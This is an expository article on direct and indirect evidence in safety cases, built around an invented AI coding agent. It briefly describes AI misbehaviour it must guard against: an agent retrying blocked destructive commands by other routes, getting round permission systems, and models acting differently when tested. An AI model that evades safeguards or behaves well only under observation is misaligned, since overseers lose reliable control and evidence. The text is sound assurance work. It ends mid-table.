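# Direct and indirect evidence in safety cases

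## What a safety case is and what makes evidence direct or indirect

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer or operator normally writes it for the people who must decide whether to build, buy, license or switch on the system. A widely cited definition comes from the UK's defence standard on safety, whose current edition is the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). The standard defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that must be convincing, understandable and sound, and show that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

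The standard defines "safe" as free from "unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm", which allows for some harm. The judgement covers one use in one setting, so an argument that a drone is safe over an empty test range does not show that it is safe over a city. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that a safety case must be about outcomes. A proper conclusion would be "The system does not pose unacceptable risk". The statement "we tested the system with the best available techniques" describes the process, and may or may not support that conclusion. The paper also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so reviewers take the system to be unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

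Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces safety cases to the UK nuclear industry, which began writing them for its designs after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and was legally required to do so from 1965. These early cases described a design and the reasons for it in prose. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor type that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown. The engineers working on the safety case had no good way to fit computers into it, so they began to require an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. The offshore industry adopted safety cases after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, report that the railways also use them, as does high-rise housing since the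 Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. They concede that industries adopt the method because it looks sensible, not because there is conclusive evidence that it works. Safety cases reached frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, in 2024, when Clymer and colleagues set out forms of argument for such systems and Buhl and colleagues used one of them to sketch a full case.

### Claims, arguments and evidence in two notations

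A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is the information that the author offers to support it. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's guidance for its own project teams, lists factual, historical, analytical, test and judgmental information as evidence. The argument explains why the evidence is enough. In all but the smallest cases, the argument has layers in which evidence supports low-level claims and those claims support higher ones, up to the claim that the system is safe.

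Safety cases used to be written as continuous prose, which reviewers struggled to follow. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, quoted by Rushby, reported in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases before they could find the argument. Diagrams were introduced to solve this problem, and the two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, and Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), from the consultancy Adelard. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the top layer of a small GSN case for an infusion pump that delivers controlled doses of insulin to patients. The table shows the parts of this case with their CAE equivalents. The last row is invented, because Hawkins's top layer does not reach any evidence.

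| Part of the pump case | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| The pump is adequately safe for routine use | Goal | Claim |
| "Routine use" means use as the user's guide describes, for the conditions in the treatment guidelines | Context | Wording of the claim, or a side-claim |
| Deal in turn with each credible hazard in the hazard log | Strategy | Argument |
| The risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) is adequately addressed; likewise hyperglycaemia and infection | Sub-goals | Subclaims |
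| Report of bench tests on the doses the pump delivers | Solution | Evidence |

Rushby finds the two notations, GSN and CAE, much alike. They use different shapes and their arrows run in opposite directions, but they differ mainly in emphasis. GSN emphasizes the structure of a case, so a reader can often understand the general argument from the diagram alone, while CAE emphasizes the justification for each step. Someone using CAE would be expected to explain why dealing with every hazard in the log is enough to deal with the risk, and would soon notice that this is true only if the log is complete.

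### Toulmin's scheme

Both notations build on an account of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave in the 1950s. Data are the facts someone starts from, and the claim is the conclusion. The warrant is the reason the data support the claim, and a rebuttal is a circumstance in which the claim might fail even though the data are correct. Suppose bench tests show that the pump never delivers more insulin than the programmed dose. The claim is that the risk of hypoglycaemia is adequately addressed, and the warrant is that hypoglycaemia comes from overdelivery. One rebuttal is that a patient who skips a meal can suffer hypoglycaemia on the programmed dose. Current writers would call this a defeater, a term that *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses for any doubt or objection that challenges a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence.

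The word "argument" has more than one meaning in safety cases. Rushby notes that safety engineers use it for what Toulmin called a warrant. The *Safety Case Development Manual* (2006) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, instead uses "Argument" for the claims themselves. "Warrant" is therefore the less ambiguous word for the link between evidence and claim.

A separate word is useful because a warrant can fail even when the evidence is good. Rushby found an example while trying to reconstruct the unstated argument behind part of DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft. The argument required, among other things, that the software requirements contain nothing the system requirements do not call for. The title of one DO-178C objective, that software requirements "are traceable to" system requirements, seems to cover this. But the text under the title describes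 the reverse check, that every relevant system requirement is included in the software requirements. A developer could do that check flawlessly and still have unwanted extras in the software.

Rushby nevertheless regrets Toulmin's influence on the field. Toulmin had in mind disputes in ethics or aesthetics, where the parties may not agree on premises. In Rushby's view, his scheme loses the great strength of logic, which is that one can check the reasoning without settling the subject matter. That complaint is fair when the scheme is used to grade a finished case, but it matters less when the scheme is used as a list of parts to look for. Either way, nearly all safety arguments are inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it, and somebody has to judge how likely it is.

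### The coding agent

An AI coding agent raises most of the problems with evidence at once, and it will serve as the standing example. The agent is a language model connected to software tools. It receives a task, such as fixing a bug, then reads and edits files, runs commands and submits the result. An invented company wants to use one on its internal software, and the safety case has to support this claim: *the agent takes a serious unauthorised action in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks.*

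Each term in the claim needs a definition before anyone can look for evidence. A task runs from when an engineer assigns it until the agent submits its work or gives up. An action is unauthorised if neither the task nor the company's rules permit it, and serious if it could do lasting damage, for example by deleting customer data, sending passwords outside the company or switching off monitoring. "The agent" means one version of the model with particular instructions, tools and access rights. The operating context is the company's own engineers, code and network. At 2,000 tasks a day, the company would complete 100,000 tasks in fifty days, so the claim still allows a serious action every couple of months.

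### Three gaps between what was observed and what is claimed

Evidence is direct when it is an observation or analysis of the very property the claim names, on the system and in the operating context the claim names. If any of these differs, the evidence is indirect, and the author needs a warrant to get across the gap. For the coding agent the position looks like this:

| Evidence | Same property? | Same system? | Same operating context? |
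|---|---|---|---|
| Checked logs of the agent's real tasks at the company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checked runs of the same agent in a copy of the company's network | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checked logs of the previous version at the company | Yes | No | Yes |
| The bare model's score on a public test of following instructions | No | In part | No |

Evidence can be indirect because testers measure a proxy, a different property that is easier to observe than the one in the claim. Sometimes they have no choice. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer must show that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below 1 in 10 million. Nobody can observe this directly, so the sketch relies on capability tests. Its warrant is that a system without certain dangerous capabilities could not cause such harm even if it tried. This is an inability argument,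 which Buhl and colleagues offer as an illustration, not as a sufficient case. The gap between the property measured and the property claimed can also be much narrower and easier to miss. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines the claim that incident monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within one day. Evidence that the monitoring can detect attacks doesn't show that it detects them within one day. If that doubt is significant and nobody can remove or mitigate it, the whole case fails.

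**A different system.** EUROCONTROL's manual makes it a basic rule that evidence must relate to the correct configuration of the system. Under ASEMS, contractors who rely on earlier experience must show that it applies to the updated system. Both rules were written for aircraft and similar equipment, which are updated comparatively slowly. A company may replace the model inside a coding agent several times a year, and new tools or access rights change the agent even when the model stays the same. To deal with this, Buhl and colleagues' sketch has the developer allow for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. The developer must write a new safety case once the system has used up that allowance.

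The Ministry of Defence warns that a normal, previously harmless function can lead to hazardous behaviour when people use the system in a new environment. A coding agent that deletes old files to free up disk space is useful on a test machine but may destroy the only copy of something on a live one. An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Habli and colleagues think new safety cases for frontier AI are generally weak on context because they mostly assess what a model can do in isolation from any particular deployment. In their view, a model does no harm on its own, and the case has to cover the people, software and organisation around it.

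All three gaps can be larger or smaller, so directness is a matter of degree. It also depends on the claim, so a result can't be called direct or indirect until the claim is specified. Suppose a model completes 4% of the tasks in a test of hacking skill. This result is as direct as evidence can be for the claim that the model scored 4%. The claim that it would score about 4% on new tasks of the same kind requires a small inference from the tested tasks to similar ones. The claim that the model cannot help a skilled attacker requires a much larger inference, because an attacker may have better tools and more patience than the testers did. The score is only weak, indirect evidence that the model is harmless, since many harms don't involve hacking.

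Even the evidence in the first row of the table is not perfectly direct, because the logs cover tasks the agent has already done and the company wants to know about future ones.

### Backing evidence, and strong and weak evidence

People often confuse the distinction between direct and indirect evidence with two others. One is between direct and backing evidence. Backing evidence shows that other evidence can be trusted, for example that the logs recorded every command or that the people who checked them knew what to look for. EUROCONTROL's manual contrasts "Direct (product-based)" with "Backing (process-based)" evidence, and aviation's rules treat this division as a formal one. Rushby's account of what he calls confidence claims gives a useful test. Such claims strengthen belief in the rest of the argument if they are true, but the main claim can still be true if they are false. For example,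 poor training of the log checkers doesn't change the agent's rate of serious actions, but it means the company knows less about that rate.

The label "process-based" can mislead, though, because it could describe both how the testers worked, which is backing for a test result, and how the developer trained the agent, which is indirect evidence about the agent itself. Hawkins wants authors to keep arguments about risk apart from arguments about confidence, because mixing them produces long, rambling cases in which readers lose sight of the hazards. He links this problem to the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review called that safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

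Toulmin's "backing" is support for the warrant, which differs from what safety engineers mean by "backing evidence". If the warrant is that agents behave in the copied network as they do in the real one, Toulmin's backing would be a comparison of how earlier agents behaved in both networks. Proof that the copied network's logs were complete would be backing evidence in the safety engineer's sense, but it would not support that warrant.

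Strength is also separate from directness. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter style of safety case, evidence must discriminate between a claim and its alternatives, including its negation, rather than merely be consistent with the claim. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) makes the same demand by having reviewers ask whether the evidence can confirm or disprove the claim. Direct evidence can be weak by this standard. Suppose the company watches its coding agent through 1,000 real tasks and sees no serious unauthorised action. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a clean run would happen about 99% of the time. If the rate were ten times worse, it would still happen about 90% of the time. The test is fully direct, but it barely helps the company distinguish between these rates. EUROCONTROL's manual warns against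 treating a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk.

Suppose the previous version of the agent did two million tasks at the same company, with the same access rights, and took one serious unauthorised action. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would have produced about 200 such actions. This record is indirect evidence because it belongs to another system, and its value depends on how much changed between the versions. The old record is far better evidence than the 1,000 new tasks if the developer only corrected the format of the agent's progress reports, but it may be worth very little if the developer retrained the model from scratch. The Ministry of Defence's standard allows both kinds of evidence. It says that tests are ordinarily preferable, but that analysis may sometimes be the only way to show that a system meets a requirement, as when engineers use the manufacturer's failure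 rates to work out how often a part will fail.

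## How a broad safety claim is divided into claims that can be tested

No single test can show that a coding agent is safe enough for a company's network. Whoever writes the safety case has to replace that claim with narrower ones, and keep dividing those until each remaining claim can be checked against evidence. Each replacement can leave out part of the broader claim. If the narrow claims could all be true while the broad one is false, the case is unsound, however good the evidence for the narrow claims is.

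Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, write that safety case writers who can argue in any way face a "bewilderment of choice". Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, studied the structure of real cases and derived a small set of standard steps, or blocks, for Claims-Argument-Evidence. Assurance 2.0 permits only five blocks: concretion, decomposition, calculation, substitution and evidence incorporation.

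### The five blocks

Authors usually work down from the broad claim, but the reasoning runs upwards. Narrower claims or evidence go into a block, and the claim above them comes out. Most blocks also need a side-claim, which states the condition under which the step works. Bloomfield and Rushby write the relation like this, where ⊃ means "implies":

side-claim ⊃ (all the subclaims ⊃ the claim above)

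This is logically the same as saying that the side-claim and the subclaims together imply the claim above. The step therefore fails if the side-claim or any subclaim is false, so the author has to support them all.

Concretion supports a vague claim with a more precise one. For example, a safety case might support the claim "the agent is safe enough to use on the company's software" with the claim "the agent takes a serious unauthorised action in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks". The side-claim is that the precise version covers everything that matters in the vague one. This side-claim would be false if the agent's main danger were a gradual build-up of insecure code, because no single action would then count as serious.

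Decomposition supports a claim about the whole with claims about its parts, which may be components, periods of time or hazards. The side-claim is that the list of parts is complete and that the property carries over from the parts to the whole, which it often doesn't. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, points out that showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe doesn't show that the aeroplane is safe. Response times are easier to combine. If three subsystems run one after another and take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, the whole system meets a limit of 10 milliseconds, provided that whatever connects them adds no more than 1 millisecond. When the parts are hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby also want the side-claim to cover combinations of hazards.

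Calculation uses a formula to derive one number from others. Suppose that two monitors each miss 1 in 100 bad actions. Multiplying these rates gives a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000, which relies on the side-claim that the monitors fail independently. If both read the same incomplete log, they will tend to miss the same actions, and the true joint rate could be close to 1 in 100.

Substitution derives a claim about one thing from a claim about another. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as a step from property A of model P to property B of model Q, where a "model" is any description of the system and its surroundings. The side-claim is that A in P ensures B in Q.

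Evidence incorporation states the evidence as a claim, such as "the agent completed 1,000 test tasks and the checkers found no serious unauthorised action". Its side-claim concerns where the evidence came from, including which version the testers ran, which tasks they used, and how they decided whether a run had gone wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest binding these records to the results, for example with a cryptographic checksum, so that they stay together and nobody can alter them unnoticed.

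### Where support becomes indirect

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, most substitutions keep either the property or the model the same. Changing the property means relying on a proxy, while changing the model means relying on a different system or operating context. Both gaps make evidence indirect, so a case passes from direct to indirect support at its substitutions. A reviewer who wants to know how much of a case rests on inference can start by finding the substitutions.

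Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example from a tutorial by Holloway. A father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver before he lets Tim drive his son to a game. He can't observe the drive in advance, so he asks whether Tim meets the legal requirements, whether he has had an accident, what reputation he has as a driver, and whether anything in his life might make him drive worse than usual. Good answers help only if these properties together make a young man a safe driver. In Holloway's version, the argument for that link is part of the case. Bloomfield and Rushby would rather have experts on young drivers develop and test the link separately, as a "theory" that many cases could cite. Tim's case would then need to show only that the theory is credible and applies to him.

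Aviation software has established theories of this kind, for example about what developers can conclude from a given standard of testing. There is not yet a comparably established theory of how well an agent's behaviour in a copied network predicts its behaviour in the live one, so the safety case itself has to include evidence on this point.

The two things need to be equivalent only for the purpose at hand. Suppose the company wants to use the previous release's good record of keeping passwords secret. The new release can write better code, work faster and make new kinds of mistakes without harming the argument, so long as it doesn't leak passwords more often. To support that side-claim, the company could plant decoy passwords in 5,000 test tasks that tempt the agent to send them out, and compare how often each release does so. But this comparison would substitute behaviour in tests for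 behaviour in real use, which needs its own side-claim. The author has to end the chain at a side-claim that reviewers accept on the present evidence or at one that the case openly records as an assumption.

### Measured claims and useful claims

Authors can easily hide a substitution by writing the conclusion they want directly above the evidence. Assurance 2.0 guards against this by using two separate claims. The measured claim states what the evidence is, the useful claim states what it means for the case, and a substitution connects them. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives an example in which the measured claim is that tests of a program met a demanding standard of coverage and found no faults. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code, meaning instructions that can never run.

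An example from the Second World War shows what can go wrong when a measured claim is not separated from a useful one. The US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where armour would best help its planes survive. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.11 in the engine. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the useful claim here is about survival, while the obvious measured claim, that the fuselage has the heaviest damage, is about damage. Confusing the two would lead to armouring the fuselage. Because all the counts came from planes that had survived, an accurate measured claim would be that the fuselage can take the heaviest damage without the loss of the plane. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended putting armour where the returning planes had no holes, since planes with heavy damage there had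 not come back.

A company could make the same mistake with its coding agent. If it studies only the incidents its monitor flagged, it learns which bad actions the monitor can catch, and may conclude that the agent takes no others.

Once the claim is split, the labels "direct" and "indirect" matter only for the useful claim, because evidence is always direct support for an accurately worded measured claim. Bloomfield and Rushby also use confirmation measures to assess how well the evidence supports the useful claim. These measures compare how well the evidence fits the claim with how well it fits the alternatives.

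### The coding agent's case as a tree

Suppose the company is about to adopt a new release of its agent, which the developer has retrained to persist longer with difficult bugs. The company has tried the release on 30,000 real tasks and tested its permission system, which blocks forbidden commands, in a copy of its network. It also has logs from the previous release. The table shows the whole argument with invented numbers. Rates are per million tasks, so the limit of 1 in 100,000 appears as 10.

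| Claim | What supports it | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent is safe enough to use on the company's internal software | Claim 2, by concretion | A rate this low is tolerable, and the definition of "serious" covers every harm that matters |
| 2. Over its first six months, this release takes a serious unauthorised action in fewer than 10 tasks per million | Claims 3, 4 and 5, by decomposition (3 + 4 + 2 = 9) | Every such action destroys data, leaks a secret or disables a safeguard, even if it consists of steps that are harmless alone |
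| 3. It destroys data in fewer than 3 | Claims 6 and 7, by calculation (200 × 1% = 2) | When the agent attempts this in a task, the chance that it succeeds is at most 1%, even if it tries again after a block |
| 4. It leaks a secret in fewer than 4 | Claim 10, by substitution. **Indirect:** different system | This release leaks secrets no more often than the previous one |
| 5. It disables a safeguard in fewer than 2 | Claim 11, by substitution. **Indirect:** different property | The agent cannot get round its permissions, for example with an engineer's password, and nobody extends them |
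| 6. It attempts to destroy data in fewer than 200 | Claim 8, by substitution. **Direct,** apart from the step from past tasks to future ones | The trial tasks are typical of the next six months |
| 7. The permission system blocks at least 99% of attempts to destroy data | Claim 9, by substitution. **Indirect:** different attempts and operating context | The agent's own attempts are no harder to block than the testers' commands, and the live system works like the copy |
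| 8. In 30,000 trial tasks, the agent made one attempt to destroy data | Trial logs, by evidence incorporation | The logs record every command, and the checkers recognised every attempt |
| 9. In the copied network, the permission system blocked 998 of 1,000 destructive commands | Test report, by evidence incorporation | The testers used the current settings and recorded the results correctly |
| 10. The previous release leaked one secret in two million tasks | Old logs, by evidence incorporation | The logs cover every channel through which a secret could leave |
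| 11. The agent's account has no permission to change a safeguard | Analysis of the live access rules, by evidence incorporation | The analysis covers every safeguard and every rule that applies to the account |

Claims 8 to 11 are measured claims, and claims 4 to 7 are the useful claims that rest on them. Only claim 6 has direct support. At a rate of 200 per million, the trial's 30,000 tasks would have produced about six attempts, and they produced one. The trial could not have supported claim 2 in this way, because even at the limit of 10 serious actions per million, it would have produced only 0.3 on average. The calculation under claim 3 avoids this problem by dividing a rate too low to observe into two quantities that testers can observe.

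Doing so requires a side-claim about repeated attempts. An agent that has learned to persist may respond to a blocked command by trying other ways to do the same thing. If it tries 20 ways, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, it will succeed in about 18% of the tasks where it makes an attempt. At 200 such tasks per million, it would destroy data in about 36, which is more than three times the limit for all serious actions together. Nothing in the table rules this out, so the company would have to let the agent keep trying in the copied network and count how often it succeeds.

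The company could have built a much smaller tree if the leak in claim 10 was the previous release's only serious unauthorised action. A single substitution would then lead from that release's record to claim 2. But the side-claim would be that retraining had not made any kind of serious unauthorised action more likely. That is hard to believe of destructive commands, because a more persistent agent may well try them more often. The larger tree uses the old record only for secrets, where the company can test with decoys whether the two releases are equivalent.

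For claim 5, the company would need to run millions of tasks to measure a rate below 2 per million, whereas an analysis of the access rules might take a day. If the agent has no way to change a safeguard, it doesn't matter how often it would try. The side-claim is the weak point because engineers sometimes leave passwords in files that an agent can read.

### How AI safety cases divide their top claim

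The coding-agent tree divides serious actions by the kind of damage they do. Clymer and colleagues instead sort safety arguments into four categories, according to the reason an AI system would not cause a catastrophe. Each category is a substitution near the top of the case, because it replaces a claim about outcomes with a claim about something else. The last column gives examples of what the side-claim would have to rule out.

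| Category | Claim that replaces "it will not cause a catastrophe" | What the side-claim must rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause one even if it tried | Abilities that the tests missed or that later changes add |
| Control | Safeguards would stop it | Ways round the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | It would behave well even though it could cause one | Good behaviour that appears only under test |
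| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe | Advisers that are mistaken or share the system's faults |

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as systems become more capable, and to combine categories within a case. The coding agent's case combines control (claims 5 and 7) with a modest form of trustworthiness (claim 6). An inability argument cannot support claim 3, because an agent that can run commands can delete files.

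Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and classified claims, arguments and evidence separately, so that authors can assemble a case from reusable templates. They have three types of claim:

- Assertion-based claims state that a system is safe, either outright or in comparison with something else.
- Constrained claims state that it is safe within given limits, such as text-only input from authorised employees.
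- Capability-limited claims state that it is safe because there are things it cannot do, owing either to outside controls or to the model itself.

Claim 2 in the coding-agent tree is a constrained claim, and claim 11 is capability-limited.

Lee and colleagues sort arguments into six types. A demonstrative argument shows that layers of safeguards together meet the safety criteria, and a comparative one shows that the system is no worse than a baseline. Risk-based arguments rely on an estimate of risk or on a risk-management framework. Causal arguments explain why a failure happened and show that a fix removed the cause. Capability-oriented arguments largely overlap with the inability and control arguments in Clymer and colleagues' scheme, and normative arguments rely on compliance with a recognised standard. The evidence falls into seven families: tests and user studies, benchmarking against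 other systems, risk models, expert judgement, formal proof, field data, and studies of the model's internal workings.

These types overlap, as Lee and colleagues intend, and work best as a checklist of options. They don't show whether the evidence is direct. Field data support claim 6 directly but claim 4 only indirectly, because the data for claim 4 come from another release. The review also found a weakness in substitution arguments, where authors often claim that a system is no worse than a baseline without saying whether anyone has shown the baseline to be safe. An author who argues that a system is safe because it is no worse than the old one must add and support the side-claim that the old system was safe.

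### Must the inner steps be deductive?

If the claims below are true, a deductive step guarantees the claim above, whereas an inductive step only makes it likely. Nobody expects the step from evidence to a claim to be deductive, since observations such as tests and reviews are nearly always incomplete. The dispute is over whether the inner steps, from claims to other claims, should be deductive.

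Rushby argues that these steps should all be deductive. If a step is inductive, its author admits to a gap in the reasoning, and that gap may contain a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the doubt in such a step is anonymous, because the author doesn't identify what may be missing. For example, an author who has dealt with every hazard on a list can conclude in an inductive case that the system is probably safe. In a deductive case, the author must also claim that the list is complete, and support this with evidence about the method of hazard analysis, its past success and the care the analysts took. This may not make the author more certain, but it lets reviewers see the doubt and assess it.

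Deductive steps also put an upper limit on the total doubt. Rushby cites a theorem of probability logic that the doubt about a deductive step's conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about its premises. The coding-agent tree has eleven premises, namely the four measured claims and the seven side-claims above them. If the company has 1% doubt about each, it can have at most 11% doubt about claim 1. With 5% doubt about each, the limit is 55%, which is too high to be useful. Inductive steps don't provide this limit, because each step adds doubt of its own.

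Some of the opponents Rushby cites say that real systems are too complex and uncertain for deduction. A deeper objection comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel's work on scientific laws. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature, but only if nothing rigid encases it, nobody is hammering one end flat, and so on without limit. If physicists can't list every condition for a simple law, safety engineers can hardly do so for a complex system. Rushby replies that this is the same problem as with the hazard list and has the same answer. The author should claim that the stated conditions are sufficient and give evidence for that claim. Rushby concedes that nobody can be certain of having found every condition, but he prefers a definite claim that reviewers can challenge to what he calls the "limp veracity of inductive arguments".

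Lee and colleagues argue for mixing kinds of reasoning. Deduction needs stable premises, and they think it is rarely enough for behaviour that emerges from training and varies with the prompt. They keep it for matters such as access controls, where it works well. For example, a system with no network access cannot send data over the network. Elsewhere they allow statistical inference, generalisation from tests, analogy with similar systems, and abduction, which is reasoning to the most likely explanation, as when engineers trace a series of crashes to a memory leak. Whoever writes the safety case has to state which kind of reasoning supports which claim.

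It is easy to mistake an inductive argument for a deductive one. Lee and colleagues classify as deductive the argument that a model's built-in properties prevent unsafe actions, but their example relies on the model's refusals "across tested scenarios", and the step from tested scenarios to all others is inductive. Under Rushby's rule, the safety case's author would have to state the side-claim that the model also refuses in untested scenarios, and reviewers would ask for the evidence.

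In practice, the two sides disagree less than this suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby want a case to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", and accept exceptions that a case's author records as assumptions or remaining risks. Rushby recommends that authors treat a case as inductive while they are still writing it. He also says assurance depends on being able to list the possibilities in advance, which is difficult for machine-learned software in an unpredictable environment.

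The deductive form is worth using for the coding agent, even though several side-claims remain uncertain, because the side-claim to the multiplication makes the problem of repeated attempts explicit. An inductive argument could hide that problem behind plausible reasoning: attempts to destroy data are rare and the permission system blocks nearly all of them, so lost data must be very rare. But a deductive argument can still rely on a side-claim that assumes the answer. Lee and colleagues give the example of an argument that a system is safe because it follows the developer's safety framework, and no system that follows the framework poses unacceptable risk. The argument is valid, but its second premise is almost everything the developer had to prove.

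## What direct testing can show and where it runs out

A clean run of 1,000 tasks can't show that the coding agent meets its limit on serious unauthorised actions. To find out how many tasks would be enough, the company can calculate how high the failure rate could be before a clean run of a given length became unlikely.

### The limit after a clean run

Let p be the chance of a serious unauthorised action in one task. If the tasks are independent of one another, the chance that n tasks in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which gets smaller as p gets larger. By convention, the upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

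(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit, meaning that if the true rate were higher, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n. Calculating a probability for the rate itself requires starting with some belief about it before the test.

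The coding agent's claim limits failures to 1 in 100,000 tasks, so the company needs about 300,000 tasks without a failure. At 2,000 tasks a day, that takes 150 days. One failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 tasks, and two raise it to about 630,000.

An agent that meets the claim can easily fail this test. If its true rate is 1 in 200,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 tasks without a failure. To have an 80% chance of passing, it needs a rate of about 1 in 1.3 million. The company can also accept an agent that doesn't meet the claim if it retrains the agent after every failure and starts counting again. An agent exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time, so if the company tests 20 such versions, it is more likely than not that at least one will pass.

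The same method works much better on the smaller claims in the coding agent's tree. One attempt to destroy data in 30,000 trial tasks gives an upper limit of 158 attempts per million, below the 200 the claim allows. Two misses in 1,000 tests of the permission system give an upper limit of 0.63%, below the allowed 1%. Multiplying these gives an upper limit of about one successful act of destruction per million tasks, with slightly less than 95% confidence because either limit could be wrong. Directly showing that there are fewer than three per million, as the tree claims, would take a million clean tasks instead of 31,000 trials, though the doubt about repeated attempts remains.

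### Failure rates that nobody can test

Aviation has far stricter targets. Rushby's *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017) cites American guidance that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour. The guidance offers this figure as an aid to engineering judgement. Engineers would need three billion test hours without such a failure to show this, or about 342,000 years of continuous operation. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 342 years.

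The requirement is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a rate of one failure per billion hours still gives about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems that could cause a catastrophe.

Two papers from 1993 concluded that testing alone cannot establish reliability at this level. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that should fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. The expected wait to see one failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

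An obvious way round this is to build the system from several less reliable parts. Three teams can each write a version of the program, and the system acts on the majority answer. If each version gives a wrong answer once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, two will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that engineers can't test the independence. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that two fail together about once in ten billion hours, but the true figure might be once in ten million. A 100-year test would probably not reveal the difference, although the system would be hundreds of times less reliable than its designers believed. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and shared errors were far more common than independence predicts. Littlewood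 and Strigini explain part of this by noting that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version gets an input wrong, another is more likely to get it wrong too, even if the teams never spoke.

Littlewood and Strigini reached their conclusion by a different route, asking what someone should expect after watching a program run without failure. If the observer begins with no idea of the failure rate, then after t₀ hours of clean running the chance of a further t clean hours is

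t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the observer should give even odds that the system will run another 1,000 hours without one. By the same rule, even odds on a billion failure-free hours require a billion failure-free hours of testing. An observer who wants even odds on a million hours, but will test for only 1,000, must already be almost that confident before the test.

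Neither paper denies that such reliable systems exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But that evidence came from many copies already in service, so it wasn't available when the decision to use them was made. The two papers mostly agree about what to do. Butler and Finelli see two options, accepting a weaker requirement or giving up on measuring the reliability by experiment, and find neither appealing.

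Butler and Finelli's argument is weaker for systems that can be tested faster than they run in real use. They calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.32 years of testing for the same requirement. Coding agents can also be tested quickly, because a company can run thousands of copies at once and might finish 300,000 tasks in a few days. The company still has to find 300,000 realistic tasks and decide whether each went wrong. Checking the logs at five minutes each would take one person about 14 working years.

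### What driverless cars have now shown

Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles a self-driving fleet would need to drive for 95% confidence. The second row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

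| What the miles have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving round the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving before putting cars on sale.

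Ten years later, Waymo's fleet has driven nearly that distance. Waymo runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas and reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The crash counts in the last column are calculated from the differences it published between the two.

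| Harm | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Waymo's crashes against the number expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
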